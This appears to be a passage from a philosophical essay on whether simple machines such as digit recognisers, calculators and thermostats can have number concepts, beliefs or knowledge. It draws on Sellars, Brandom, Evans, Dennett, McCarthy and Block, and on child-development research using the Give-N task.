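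Brandom also finds an easily overlooked requirement in Sellars, that someone who says "that's red" must commit himself to the claim and may have to defend it or take it back. In Sellars's example, John works in a tie shop and reliably tells green ties from blue ones until the shop installs electric lights. Under the lights, he calls some ties green that turn out in daylight to be blue. He learns to say only that a tie *looks* green. He is still inclined to call it green, but he no longer endorses that claim.

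Wellons, who misread the floor display in the lift, could have withheld judgment by saying only that the figure looked like an "8" from where he stood. A recogniser with an eleventh label for "unreadable" could also withhold judgment. But John does so because of his other beliefs, about lamps, daylight and what happened with earlier ties, whereas a simple recogniser would do so only because some measurement fell below a threshold.

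### What follows from "this is five"

Suppose a panel shows how many eggs are in a box that holds six, and it shows "5". The reader can conclude that there are more than four eggs, that two people can't share them equally because five is odd, that the box is one egg short, and that anyone who counted seven made a mistake. He can also reason in the other direction and conclude that there should be five eggs if he put in two and then three.

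A recogniser pointed at a panel showing 5 outputs only the label "5". None of its states stands for "more than four", "odd", "one short of six" or "not seven". It never outputs "5" and "7" together, but only because its output is limited to one label at a time, whatever the labels stand for. If an engineer added the label "odd", the recogniser could output "5" or "odd" but not both, even though five is odd.

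The engineer could instead add four lamps, marked "more than four", "odd", "one short of six" and "not seven", with a table that lights the right ones for each digit. All four would come on for "5" and for no other digit. Yet it would be strange to say that the lamps had given the machine a concept. A reader can draw further conclusions from "odd", such as the unequal shares, but nothing in the machine depends on that lamp. The "one short of six" lamp lights only for "5", so it is in effect a second label for the same figure.

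The calculator does better because it can get from 5 to 6 by adding 1. Brandom, borrowing from Kant, calls responses to the world blind if no inferences connect them, and inferences empty if none of them starts from such a response. The recogniser's responses are blind in this sense, and the calculator's inferences are empty. A phone app that photographs a printed sum and displays the answer has some of both abilities, though it responds only to print.

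Even the app has nothing like a commitment it could take back. A reader who puts five eggs and then seven more into an empty crate and counts thirteen will decide he miscounted. The app would read a "13" as readily as a "12", and nothing in it would treat the two as conflicting.

### Evans's generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a related condition, the *generality constraint*, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. A person who can think that the lift is on the fifth floor and that the café is on the third can also think that the lift is on the third floor, whether or not he believes it. He can do this because his idea of the lift and his idea of being on the third floor are separate components, which he can reuse in other thoughts.

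The display has no such components. Its code 0101 lights five bars, but no part of the code picks out a thing for another part to describe. The recogniser's label "5" doesn't have two parts either. One could add a second camera, so that the recogniser reads two panels, A and B, and have it print the panel's letter before the digit. A machine that can print "A5" and "B3" can also print "A3" and "B5". It now recombines its symbols as Evans requires, but nobody would say that the second camera had given it thoughts. Thinkers have to meet Evans's constraint, but a machine could meet it without being a thinker.

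The calculator is very good at recombining numbers and operations. If it can work out 3 + 5 and 7 × 2, it can also work out 3 × 2 and 7 + 5, and it can apply almost any operation it has a key for to almost any number it can store. But unlike the reader, it can't combine five with eggs, floors or Tuesdays.

It isn't clear that anyone, including the reader, can think that five is asleep, so philosophers often restrict the constraint to a reasonable range of combinations of concepts. They also disagree about how strict it should be. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version, then defends a weaker one.

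Evans also thought that picking up a name and using it is easy, but having an adequate idea of what the name stands for is hard. Sainsbury (2025) discusses the apparent tension between these views in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*. If using a name were enough to let someone think about its bearer, such thinking could hardly be so demanding. Evans was writing about names for individual things, but small children seem to learn number words long before they learn what the words stand for.

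### Children who can count but can't give five

A two-and-a-half-year-old girl counts her crackers, "one, two, three". Her father asks how many she has, and she says "one, two, three" again. When he asks for two, she hands him all three. Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026) open *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* with this scene, which they say is common.

Psychologists use the Give-N task to study whether children understand number words. An experimenter puts out a pile of toys, perhaps ten or fifteen plastic fish, and asks the child for a certain number of them. Benson Schaeffer and colleagues used the task in 1974, and Karen Wynn refined it in 1990. Wynn's 1992 study followed twenty American children for up to seven months.

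Wynn found that most children of two and a half gave one object when she asked for one. When she asked for two or more, most of them handed over a handful, and Condry and Spelke (2008) note that its size was unrelated to the word she had used. The children had used these same words when they counted. Wynn called such children grabbers. The others, whom she called counters, counted out the number she asked for, and most were over three and a half.

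According to Wynn, children learn the first few number words one at a time and in order. A *one-knower* can give one object when asked but not two, a *two-knower* can give one or two but not three, and so on. After learning "three" or "four", the child grasps what psychologists call the *cardinal principle*, that the last word of a count gives the number of things counted. She should then be able to give any number she can count to. Children can often recite the first few number words at age two, and they usually learn what the first three or four mean between the ages of two and four.

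Le Corre and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, report that children who are still learning to count sometimes apply the last word of a count to the last object instead of the whole set. For such a child, "five" is more like a name for the fifth object. Telling her to count doesn't help much. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015) describe children who didn't use the count even when asked to count the objects they had given and correct the number.

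Nelson thinks Brandom's account fits a related case, in which a child can answer "how many marbles?" but can't hand over a requested number of them. The child has learned when to apply a number word but not what follows from applying it. The girl with the crackers can say "three" at the right moment, as the parrot can say "red", but can't yet act on "two".

But children know something about number words before they can pass the task. According to Wellwood and colleagues (2012), Wynn found that children of two and a half already understand that these words describe how many things there are, about a year before they know which number each word refers to. Sarnecka and Wright (2013) describe three tests of whether children understand that each number word refers to a particular number. Children passed two of them before they understood the cardinal principle.

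Silver and colleagues' results include an example of this early knowledge. They showed children pairs of pictures over a video call and asked questions such as "Which has 2 cupcakes?". Eleven of the children were one-knowers, who couldn't reliably give two of anything. Two of the questions included a picture with a single object. One asked for one duck, with three ducks as the alternative, and the other asked for two cupcakes, with one cupcake as the alternative. The one-knowers got 21 of these 22 answers right (95.45%). So at least ten of the eleven picked the two cupcakes, and they can't have done it by always choosing the picture with more objects, because they would then have picked the three ducks too.

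Perhaps the children knew what "one" meant and assumed that "two" meant something else. Eleven children are too few to prove much, but if this is right, part of a child's first grasp of "two" is that it rules out "one". Sellars and Brandom ask for this kind of connection, and it comes before the child can reliably produce a pair.

The psychologist Susan Carey has an influential account of how children get from the first few number words to the rest. They begin with a list of words that have little meaning to them and gradually learn what the words mean. Crucially, they notice that adding one object to a set takes them to the next word on the list, so that "one short of six" becomes part of what "five" means. Sarnecka and Carey used Give-N to divide 73 children aged two to four into those who could give only some of the numbers in their count list and those who had the cardinal principle,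 to find out what the second group had understood.

### What the task measures

In *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task*, Wege, Bourque and colleagues (2025) reviewed 210 articles with results from over 15,000 children. Almost nine-tenths of the articles came from North America and Europe. They found no standard version of the task. Among studies that set a minimum score for the cardinal principle, the minimum was success up to six in 56%, up to five in 38% and up to four in 6%.

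The studies also differ in how they score a child who gives two fish when asked for "two" and again when asked for "five". About half of the studies that assign children to levels count the second answer against her knowledge of "two", so the same child could be a two-knower in one study and a one-knower in another. The stricter rule fits Brandom's view that knowing what "two" means includes knowing what it excludes.

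Some children don't fit Wynn's stages. Wege and colleagues mention work by Attila Krajcsi and Edina Fintor on children who can give five objects but fail at six or seven, which shouldn't happen if a single insight covers all the larger numbers. FORRT's *Children's acquisition of the number words and the counting system*, a record of attempts to repeat Wynn's 1992 study, lists a 2021 attempt as a failure because children took far longer to learn than she assumed. This result counts against her timetable more than against her stages. Sarnecka and colleagues say researchers have also found the stages in speakers of Japanese and Mandarin.

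A more basic worry is that the task underestimates children. Wynn allowed that a child might have the concept but not yet know how to use it to make a set. But Wege and colleagues report that in Le Corre's study, the children who could give only small numbers also lacked an understanding of the cardinal principle in a task with a counting puppet, so their difficulty isn't only in making the set.

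Silver and colleagues used their pictures to look for partial knowledge. They tested 143 children aged three years four months to four years three months, who could recite the numbers up to about 14 on average. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% correct answers on average.

| Highest number given reliably | Children | Correct if one picture showed a number the child could give | Correct if the smaller number was one or two above that |
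|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 88% |
| 1 | 11 | 95% | 55% |
| 2 | 29 | 79% | 65% |
| 3 | 15 | 87% | 63% |
| 4 | 17 | 92% | 61% |
| 5 | 15 | 82% | 47% |
| 6 (the most asked for) | 54 | 92% | 52% |

Only 54 of the children could reliably give six. Taken together, the children scored 57% when the smaller number was one or two above their level, slightly better than guessing, and 51% when it was higher than that. This is some evidence that children learn what a number word means gradually, but only for numbers just beyond those they can already give.

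Give-N can't test whether a machine has a concept. The packing machine that reads order slips and puts the right number of eggs in a box would pass easily. Even a machine that could pack no more than six eggs would be credited with the cardinal principle, because most versions of the task rarely ask for more than six. Psychologists take a child's success at six as evidence that she has learned a rule that also covers seven and eight. An engineer doesn't have to infer the packing machine's rule from its performance, because she can look at how it counts.

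### The letter A

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, argued in the early 1980s that even sorting letters is very hard. He was responding to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose program Metafont can draw a huge variety of As from a single description by adjusting settings for features such as width and thickness. Hofstadter argued that no fixed set of templates or settings could produce every possible A, because a designer can always invent another that readers will recognise. He thought that recognising letters this flexibly requires understanding what the parts of an A do, how far one can alter them, and how the A relates to the other letters in its style.

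The seven bars provide a small example of the last point. Engineers who need sixteen symbols instead of ten add the letters A to F, and they show the "b" by lighting every bar except the top and upper right ones. On panels that leave the top bar off the "6", a "6" looks the same. A reader who has seen a "6" with a top bar elsewhere on the panel can conclude that a shape without one is a "b". The reader identifies the symbol by inference, since matching the shape to a template for either symbol could not settle which it is.

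Hofstadter's group later worked on Letter Spirit, a program meant to take a few letters in some style and design the rest of the alphabet to match. Its letters are made from a grid of 56 short lines. A recogniser could have a table entry for each of the 128 patterns that seven bars give, but not for each of the 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, that 56 lines give. According to *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), the group collected nearly 300 fonts. By 1995 it had built only the part of the program that recognises letters, which used hand-written rules and didn't learn.

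Neural networks have since done much of what Letter Spirit was designed to do. In *Learning Typographic Style*, Baluja (2016) trained networks to use four letters of a font to determine whether another letter belonged to it and to generate the remaining letters. He tested them on thousands of fonts not used in training, and never explicitly specified which features belonged to the letter and which to the style.

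This supports Hofstadter's claim that recognising letters takes more than a stock of templates. But a network can draw a convincing A for a new font without using the fact that A is a vowel or that it comes before B. Someone who had never learned to read might also get good at matching letters to fonts. An inferentialist like Brandom can admire flexible recognition as an achievement and still ask what the machine can infer from "A".

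### Parrots, dogs and the number of inferences

One objection to the inferential test is that it excludes animals by definition. The British philosopher Michael Dummett imagined a dog that stands its ground against one attacker but runs from two or more. He held that nothing a dog could do would justify crediting it with number concepts, because people have no words for exactly what it recognises. This seems hasty, since the lack of words may only reflect the limits of our vocabulary.

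Nelson instead accepts Brandom's standard for the sake of argument and claims that a real parrot met it. Alex, an African grey, worked with the scientist Irene Pepperberg for thirty years. She trained him by having two people act out questions and answers in front of him, with one playing the pupil and sometimes making Alex's mistakes.

Alex could say how many objects were in a set of up to six, and was right 78.9% of the time in early tests. Nelson thinks this shows more than naming colours does, because of a point made by the German logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a deck of cards and asks "how many?", you can't answer until you know whether to count cards or packs. A number always belongs to things *of some kind*. In logical notation, "there are exactly two Fs" becomes

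∃x∃y (Fx & Fy & x ≠ y & ∀z (Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y))).

In words, the formula for two means that there is an F, there is another F, and nothing else is an F. The three crackers the girl gave her father met the first two conditions but not the last. The corresponding formula for five would need six variables, five for the things and one to rule out anything else, and ten clauses to specify that no two of the five are the same thing.

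Pepperberg showed the parrot Alex trays of red and blue objects made of wood and wool, and asked how many there were of one colour and material. If she asked about blue wood, he had to pick out those objects before he could answer. The dot network didn't have to select what to count, because every picture contained only one kind of thing.

Pepperberg also reversed the question by showing Alex a mixed tray and asking which colour there were six of. He was right 87.9% of the time, without training for this task. When she asked about a number that no colour matched, he began to answer "none", a word nobody had taught him to use in this way. So Alex could go from objects to a number word and back, which many two-year-olds can't do. He also added up objects hidden under two cups, and 84.3% of his first attempts were correct. But he kept saying that five and nothing made "six", even after correction,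 which would be strange if he had a firm grasp of five.

Sceptics about talking animals often mention Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the movements of people watching him. Nelson argues that Pepperberg controlled for this. A more serious problem is that a short computer program could keep the blue objects, keep the wooden ones among them and count what remained, and could also run the search in reverse. If that is enough for number concepts, the program has them too. Otherwise, Nelson needs to identify something more about Alex, perhaps that he used these words to get things he wanted from people who answered him.

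Nelson also considers the reply that Alex made some of the right connections but too few of them. Nobody grasps everything that follows from "five", so the number required must be between one and all. Picking a number would be arbitrary, and demanding as many as a typical human adult makes would beg the question. The same difficulty arises with the lamps on the recogniser, because it is implausible that adding one more lamp would ever turn a machine without the concept into a machine with it.

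Brandom says that having conceptual abilities is "not an all-or-none affair", and the results from children learning number words fit this fairly well. A one-knower, who knows the exact meaning only of "one", has part of the meaning of "two" if she picks two cupcakes over one. A child who can give five but fails at six is further along, and a child who sees that each new number word means one more is further still.

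Having a concept can be a matter of degree even if the recogniser has none of the concept of five. A device that draws no consequences from "5" would be at zero on the scale. The calculator is harder to place, because it can do more sums than Alex or any child, but it can't point to the right cupcakes, as the one-knower can. A single scale for the concept of five would have to rank these abilities against each other, and neither Sellars nor Brandom explains how to do that.

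## Whether the machine can be said to know or understand

Someone who doubts that a recogniser has the concept of five may still say that it knows a "5" when it is shown one. Knowing might require less than having a concept, because on some accounts it takes little more than a reliable connection between the facts and the response.

### A good thermometer

The philosopher David Armstrong compared knowledge that people don't infer from anything else, such as that the room is warm, to the reading on a thermometer. Some knowledge must be of this kind. If we could know things only by knowing reasons for them, we would need reasons for those reasons, and so on without end.

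A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a room at 15 corresponds to a false belief. If it is stuck at 20 and the room happens to be at 20, it corresponds to a belief that is true by luck. A good thermometer corresponds to knowledge, because its construction ensures that it reads 20 only when the temperature is 20. In *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)*, a chapter of his *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), Armstrong defends the view that knowledge needs a law-like connection of this sort between a belief and the thing believed. In the simplest version, a person's belief that p is knowledge if p is true and

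the person has some property H such that, by a law of nature, anyone who has H and believes that p is right.

He complicated this in response to objections, but the simple version shows why the recogniser looks like a good candidate. For the recogniser that tests only bars b and e, H must include being connected to a powered panel that is showing one of the ten digits. Under those conditions, the label "5" guarantees that the panel is showing a "5". A thermometer also needs suitable conditions, since it becomes inaccurate if the sun shines on it.

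But H can't include just anything. A recogniser that always outputs "5" is perfectly reliable if someone connects it only to panels stuck on "5", but nobody would say it knew what they were showing.

Bertrand Russell gave an example of the same fault. A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is running, and it happens to show the right time. He has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is. A digital clock frozen at 5:55 shows the right time twice a day, and at those moments it lights exactly the bars that a working clock would light. The dot-counting program that seems to have answered "0" every time had the same fault, since it was right about the empty pictures without detecting any of them.

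A single correct output can't show whether a machine knows anything, because a recogniser jammed on one label is still right when that digit appears. We also need to know whether the machine would have given a different label if the digit had been different, as a working recogniser would.

### Mr Truetemp

Armstrong used the thermometer to explain how a belief must be connected to the facts to count as knowledge. His account of knowledge begins with a chapter titled "Knowledge entails true belief", so he wasn't claiming that thermometers know the temperature. The recogniser may likewise be connected to the facts in the right way without having a belief.

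An example invented by the American philosopher Keith Lehrer suggests that a thermometer would need more than belief to know the temperature. Without telling a man called Mr Truetemp, a surgeon has put a tiny device in his head that measures the temperature and makes him think of it. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees, and accepts this without wondering why or checking a thermometer. Because of the device, he is always right. Lehrer holds that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea that the information is correct.

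People who side with Armstrong can reply that this asks too much, since small children know where their toys are without having any opinion about how reliable their eyes are. They can also say that Truetemp is a misleading case, because an adult who keeps having precise thoughts about the temperature ought to be suspicious of them. If he had checked those thoughts against a thermometer for a week, most people would be more willing to say that he knew the temperature.

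Engineers often build recognisers that give a confidence score with each label, such as "5, 98%". Even if 98 out of every 100 labels with that score are correct, the score is just another reading and doesn't show that the machine grasps its own reliability. If the surgeon gave Truetemp a second device that made him feel exactly as confident as he should, he would still know no more about where his thoughts came from. By Lehrer's standard, the recogniser would need some view of itself and of how its labels come to be right, and by Armstrong's it would still need a belief.

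### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argues that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He considers it legitimate to say that a machine has a belief if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He attributes three beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. When Searle once asked him what his thermostat believed, McCarthy listed these three beliefs.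 Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account of the exchange, in which Searle calls McCarthy's view his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer and admires McCarthy's courage.

McCarthy acknowledges that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat. He chose it because such a simple case shows what crediting a machine with beliefs involves. His general method is to assign sentences expressing beliefs to the machine's states, then judge the assignment as a whole. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, come from observation or other beliefs, and include some of their own obvious consequences. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Among assignments that explain the behaviour equally well, he prefers the one with the fewest beliefs, so he assigns none to a stone.

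The recogniser does moderately well by these standards. Its ten beliefs, from "The panel shows a 0" to "The panel shows a 9", would come from observation and never conflict. But it has no goal that these beliefs could help it pursue, unless someone attaches it to a packing machine. The bare display does worse. If bar b burns out, the decoder keeps sending current to it, so no state of the decoder is a plausible belief about what the panel is showing.

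McCarthy's best case for talking this way comes from a repair. His house was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, because a stuck valve had prevented the system from turning off the flow of hot water. Someone repairing the calculator with crossed wires might likewise say that it knows that 1 + 1 is two and only shows it wrongly, and would then look for the fault in the right place, between the adding circuit and the panel.

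Ascribing beliefs to a machine is useful to someone repairing it, but commits the repairer to very little. McCarthy himself says that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because our sentence "the room is too cold" has parts and the thermostat's state doesn't. If so, the "belief" fails Evans's generality constraint, and someone who thinks beliefs are made of concepts will say it isn't a belief.

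### Believing as being predictable

Dennett attributes beliefs to the thermostat on different grounds. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one predicts this using the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

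The strategy works almost all the time on people, and it also works on most mammals and on chess computers. It works a little on clams, thermostats and even apple trees, which a gardener may describe as cautious about concluding that it is spring. Dennett holds that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour people can use this strategy to predict reliably and in many instances.

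One objection is that this makes everything a believer. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. He answers that we gain nothing from this prediction, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

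The intentional stance works little better for the recogniser with wires only from b and e. Someone who treats it as an agent that wants to label digits correctly will predict that it outputs "5" for a lit "5" but not for an unplugged panel, because a sensible agent can see that there is no digit there. It outputs "5" for the unplugged panel too. A description of the circuit ("5" when b and e are both dark) predicts both outputs correctly and is shorter. One could correct the intentional prediction by adding that the recogniser believes that anything with b and e dark is a "5", but that only restates the circuit in mental vocabulary, much as attributing desires to the lectern restated that it wasn't moving.

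A more intelligent observer might use physics instead of beliefs to explain people too. Dennett takes this objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict everything human beings do by tracking their particles. These Martians would no more need to attribute beliefs to people than engineers need to attribute them to thermostats, and it would seem to follow that people are believers only to observers with limited intelligence.

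Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order in countless other ways, with other movements or another telephone, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Someone who doesn't see what these ways have in common has missed a pattern in the world. In another of his examples, a woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home. A human eavesdropper can predict that somebody will arrive by car within the hour, carrying wine. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route.

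### When the attribution is idle

This reply works for stockbrokers because no single physical description covers all the ways of placing an order. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes making this a condition on any talk of beliefs. Under his *unity condition*, we may explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only if doing so groups episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common.

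Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so there is no need to say that the creature wants food or thinks it has found some. But suppose an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its surroundings on these occasions may have nothing in common except that it can do something to get food, and its movements may have nothing in common except that they tend to bring food. Then it is reasonable to say that the animal wants food and thinks it can get some. Bennett thinks the thermostat fails this test, which would explain why people feel that it is simply wrong to attribute thoughts to it. A sufficiently versatile machine, however, would pass the test just as an animal would.

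McCarthy partly answers this by pointing out that thermostats measure temperature in different ways, while the beliefs he assigns them vary less than their mechanisms do. The beliefs therefore describe something that different thermostats have in common. But a plain description of what thermostats are for, such as "it turns on the heat when the room is colder than the setting," also applies to all of them and doesn't mention beliefs.

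The two-wire recogniser resembles Bennett's sea creature, since b and e are dark every time it outputs "5". A handwriting recogniser is a harder case, because handwritten 5s vary so much that perhaps the only short description of what they share is that they are 5s. That would meet Bennett's condition for the input, but the output is still the same label every time, and nothing shows that the machine wants anything. For the calculator, the key presses 2 + 3, 9 − 4 and 35 ÷ 7 have nothing in common except that the answer is five, so describing what the machine does requires arithmetic, but it doesn't require saying that the machine believes the answer or wants to give it.

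Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could interest anyone, and he explains well what it lacks. Very little about its control mechanism concerns heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. The two-wire recogniser is just as easy to reassign. If its wires were connected to switches on two doors, it would signal when both doors were shut.

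Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel and looks for the cheapest supplier. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and reduces the number of other jobs it could be used for. Eventually nobody can think of another setting in which it would work, and Dennett is then ready to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He does not think there is a definite point at which it begins to have them.

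### Whether calculating is thinking

A calculator at least does something that people regard as mental work when they do it themselves. Hauser and Rapaport debated what follows from this at a philosophy meeting in Chicago in 1991. Hauser's argument about his calculator, Cal, takes three lines:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

The argument is valid if its words keep the same meaning throughout. Most people accept both premises until they see the conclusion, then tend to say that Cal doesn't *really* calculate because it lacks something that real calculating requires. Hauser rejects any such requirement that, applied to people, would show that they don't think or that we could never tell whether they do.

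He uses this rule against the objection that a calculator has no will of its own and does only what people make it do. If our evidence of freedom is the feeling of acting freely, each of us has that evidence only in our own case and could never know that anyone else thinks. If the feeling isn't evidence, we can't even be sure about ourselves. Rapaport agrees, and adds that calculators sometimes do things their users don't expect. For example, many calculators raise a number to a power if you press the multiplication key once and then the equals key repeatedly, though the manual often doesn't mention it.

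Hauser considers the objection that Cal's symbols are about nothing. He replies that Searle's version ultimately depends on consciousness, and that Dretske's requires no more contact with the world than Cal can get by counting key presses.

Hauser takes more seriously the objection that Cal can do only one thing, and that calculating may be thinking only when it belongs to a mind with many connected abilities. He imagines that his laptop, Sparky, runs a program that does arithmetic exactly as Cal does. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can also run other programs. Hauser could also follow Cal's procedure with pencil and paper, and he would then be calculating. He asks his opponents to say which other abilities are necessary, how many, and above all why. This is a reasonable demand, though Rapaport points out that Sparky is a poor example of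 a mind with many abilities, because its programs are unrelated and word processing is hardly a mental ability.

### Minimal and maximal thinking

Rapaport's main reply is that the conclusion is true in one sense of "thinking" and false in another. In the *minimal* sense, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability. Cal can do arithmetic, so Cal thinks in this sense, which should surprise nobody. In the *maximal* sense, a thing thinks if it has all or most of the mental abilities that people have. Rapaport treats this as roughly the ability to hold a conversation that a judge couldn't tell from a person's, and calculating isn't thinking in that sense. He would likewise say that the thermostat has beliefs only in a very weak sense of "belief".

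The truth of many everyday remarks about machines depends on what knowing requires. "The lift knows which floor it's on" is true if knowing requires only a reliable internal record, and false if it requires a belief that the knower could defend.

Hauser replies that it is hardly trivial to show that Cal thinks even in the minimal sense, because Searle and Dretske deny that calculators calculate at all. He also doubts that "think" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Similarly, Hauser has more mental abilities than his cat, who certainly knows where her food bowl is, but both think. If thinking required human conversation, the cat would not think.

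He seems to be right that a difference of degree doesn't give a word two meanings. But the comparison with water shows only that if Cal thinks, it thinks in the same sense we do. Searle could accept that and still deny that Cal thinks at all. The first premise, that calculating is thinking, is also less obvious than it looks. It sounds true because the people we have seen calculating were usually also checking their work and wondering whether the total was plausible. If they had done neither, someone might still say they were calculating but no longer be sure that they were thinking.

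Rapaport tests the minimal sense by considering simpler and simpler calculators. By Hauser's argument, a calculator that can only add would still think, and so presumably would one that can only add 2 and 3. Rapaport then considers a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, which he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, and a sheet of paper with "2 + 3 = 5" on it. He suspects that the boundary falls between machines that run and things that just lie there. This excludes the cardboard, but a motor that turned it over at the press of a button would make it a machine that runs without bringing it any closer to thinking.

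### Right answers from a jukebox

The cardboard always gives the right answer, so correct answers alone may not show understanding. A device might get every answer right without grasping how the answers are connected.

Block worked out the most extreme case in papers from 1978 and 1981. He used it to criticize the *Turing test*, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some people have defined intelligence as passing this test.

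Suppose the test lasts an hour. The judge can type only so many characters in that time, so the number of possible opening messages is finite. Block imagines programmers who list them all and write one sensible reply to each, pretending to be his Aunt Bubbles to make the task easier. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the reply might be that he should ask her nephew, who is a professor. Under each reply, the programmers list everything the judge might type next, with a reply to each, and continue until they have covered every conversation that fits in an hour. During the test, the machine finds the judge's message in the list, gives the reply next to it, and moves to the list under that reply.

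This machine would do as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles, but in Block's opinion it has "the intelligence of a jukebox", because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. No such machine could exist, since a keyboard with fifty keys allows about 10¹⁷⁰ messages of a hundred characters and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that he is criticising a definition. If being intelligent simply meant passing the test, an unintelligent machine that passed would be a contradiction, but this machine is impossible only because of its size.

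Block objects that looking up a stored reply is an unintelligent way of producing one, whoever does it. He isn't demanding that a machine think as we do, which he accepts would be narrow-minded.

Block also gives a real example from 1991, when he was a referee at a restricted Turing test held by the Boston Computer Museum. Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a human being. It was a version of ELIZA, an old program that looks for key words in what someone types and returns a prepared response, often with "you" and "me" exchanged. When a judge ended a remark with "aren't you?", it returned a garbled sentence with "aren't you" still on the end. The judges could have exposed it in a few minutes if they had known what to try. Aunt Bubbles's machine doesn't have this weakness, because its list already contains an answer to every question.

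### Artificial arithmetic

The same contrast is easier to see in arithmetic, because we know exactly what the shortcut is. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) describes a world where people can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by having experts type in sums one at a time, for numbers from zero to one hundred. If someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the machine shows "Error: Outrange", although anyone who understands the words can see that the answer is four hundred. Philosophers there conclude that machines only simulate addition. Others recommend storing more facts, having the machine learn sums from sets of apples or read them on the web, copying the brain, or waiting for faster computers.

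None of them sees that a short general procedure would be enough. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, compares their machines to tape recorders, which can play back "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven" but can't produce a sum that nobody recorded.

For long numbers, the usual procedure for addition needs far fewer stored cases than a table of sums. There are 10ⁿ numbers with up to n digits, so a table for adding any two of them needs 10ⁿ × 10ⁿ = 10²ⁿ entries. The procedure works from right to left, one column at a time. The result in each column depends only on the two digits and whether there is a 1 to carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, however long the numbers are.

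| Digits in each number | Entries in a stored table | Cases in the column procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 200 |
| 8 | 10,000,000,000,000,000 | 200 |

Right answers alone can't rule out that a machine is looking them up in a stored table. But a pocket calculator that adds any two eight-digit numbers correctly must be using some sort of procedure, because it has no room for a table of every sum. There are so many that a person typing in one a second would need more than 300 million years to get through them.

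### Whether a shorter table is understanding

There is a good case for connecting compression with understanding. Someone who notices that 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 are equal can shorten the single-digit addition table from 100 entries to 55. If she also notices that adding zero changes nothing, she needs only 45. She saves entries by seeing how the sums are connected, and the usual account of understanding requires seeing such connections. The column procedure depends on a much more important connection, that ten in one column equals one in the next. *Artificial Addition* makes a related point about real computers, which can add large numbers because they store each one as an ordered row of digits and not as a single label without parts.

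But some compression has nothing to do with understanding. The decoder's simplified rules are short because of how people happen to draw the digits, not because of any fact about numbers. Given 1010, which would be the code for ten if the codes continued, the rules light every bar except c, and the resulting shape isn't a digit. The column procedure, by contrast, still produces correct sums when given longer numbers than before. Compression can therefore be evidence of understanding only if it carries over to new cases.

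It would also be unfair to deny that a machine knows or understands something just because it looks things up. Column addition still depends on 200 memorised cases, and most people know by heart that 7 + 8 is 15. What matters is how much a person or machine can do with what it has memorised.

The calculator uses a procedure that carries over, so it meets the condition the people in Yudkowsky's story couldn't meet. One could say it understands addition in a minimal sense, to go with Rapaport's minimal thinking. But children can learn to carry the 1 without knowing why. Asked to add 5 and 7 in base 8, a child like this will write "12". A child who sees that the carried 1 stands for a full group can work out that the group is now eight and write "14". The decimal calculator shows "12", like the first child. An engineer could add a key for base 8, but then the engineer would have made the adjustment,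 not the calculator.

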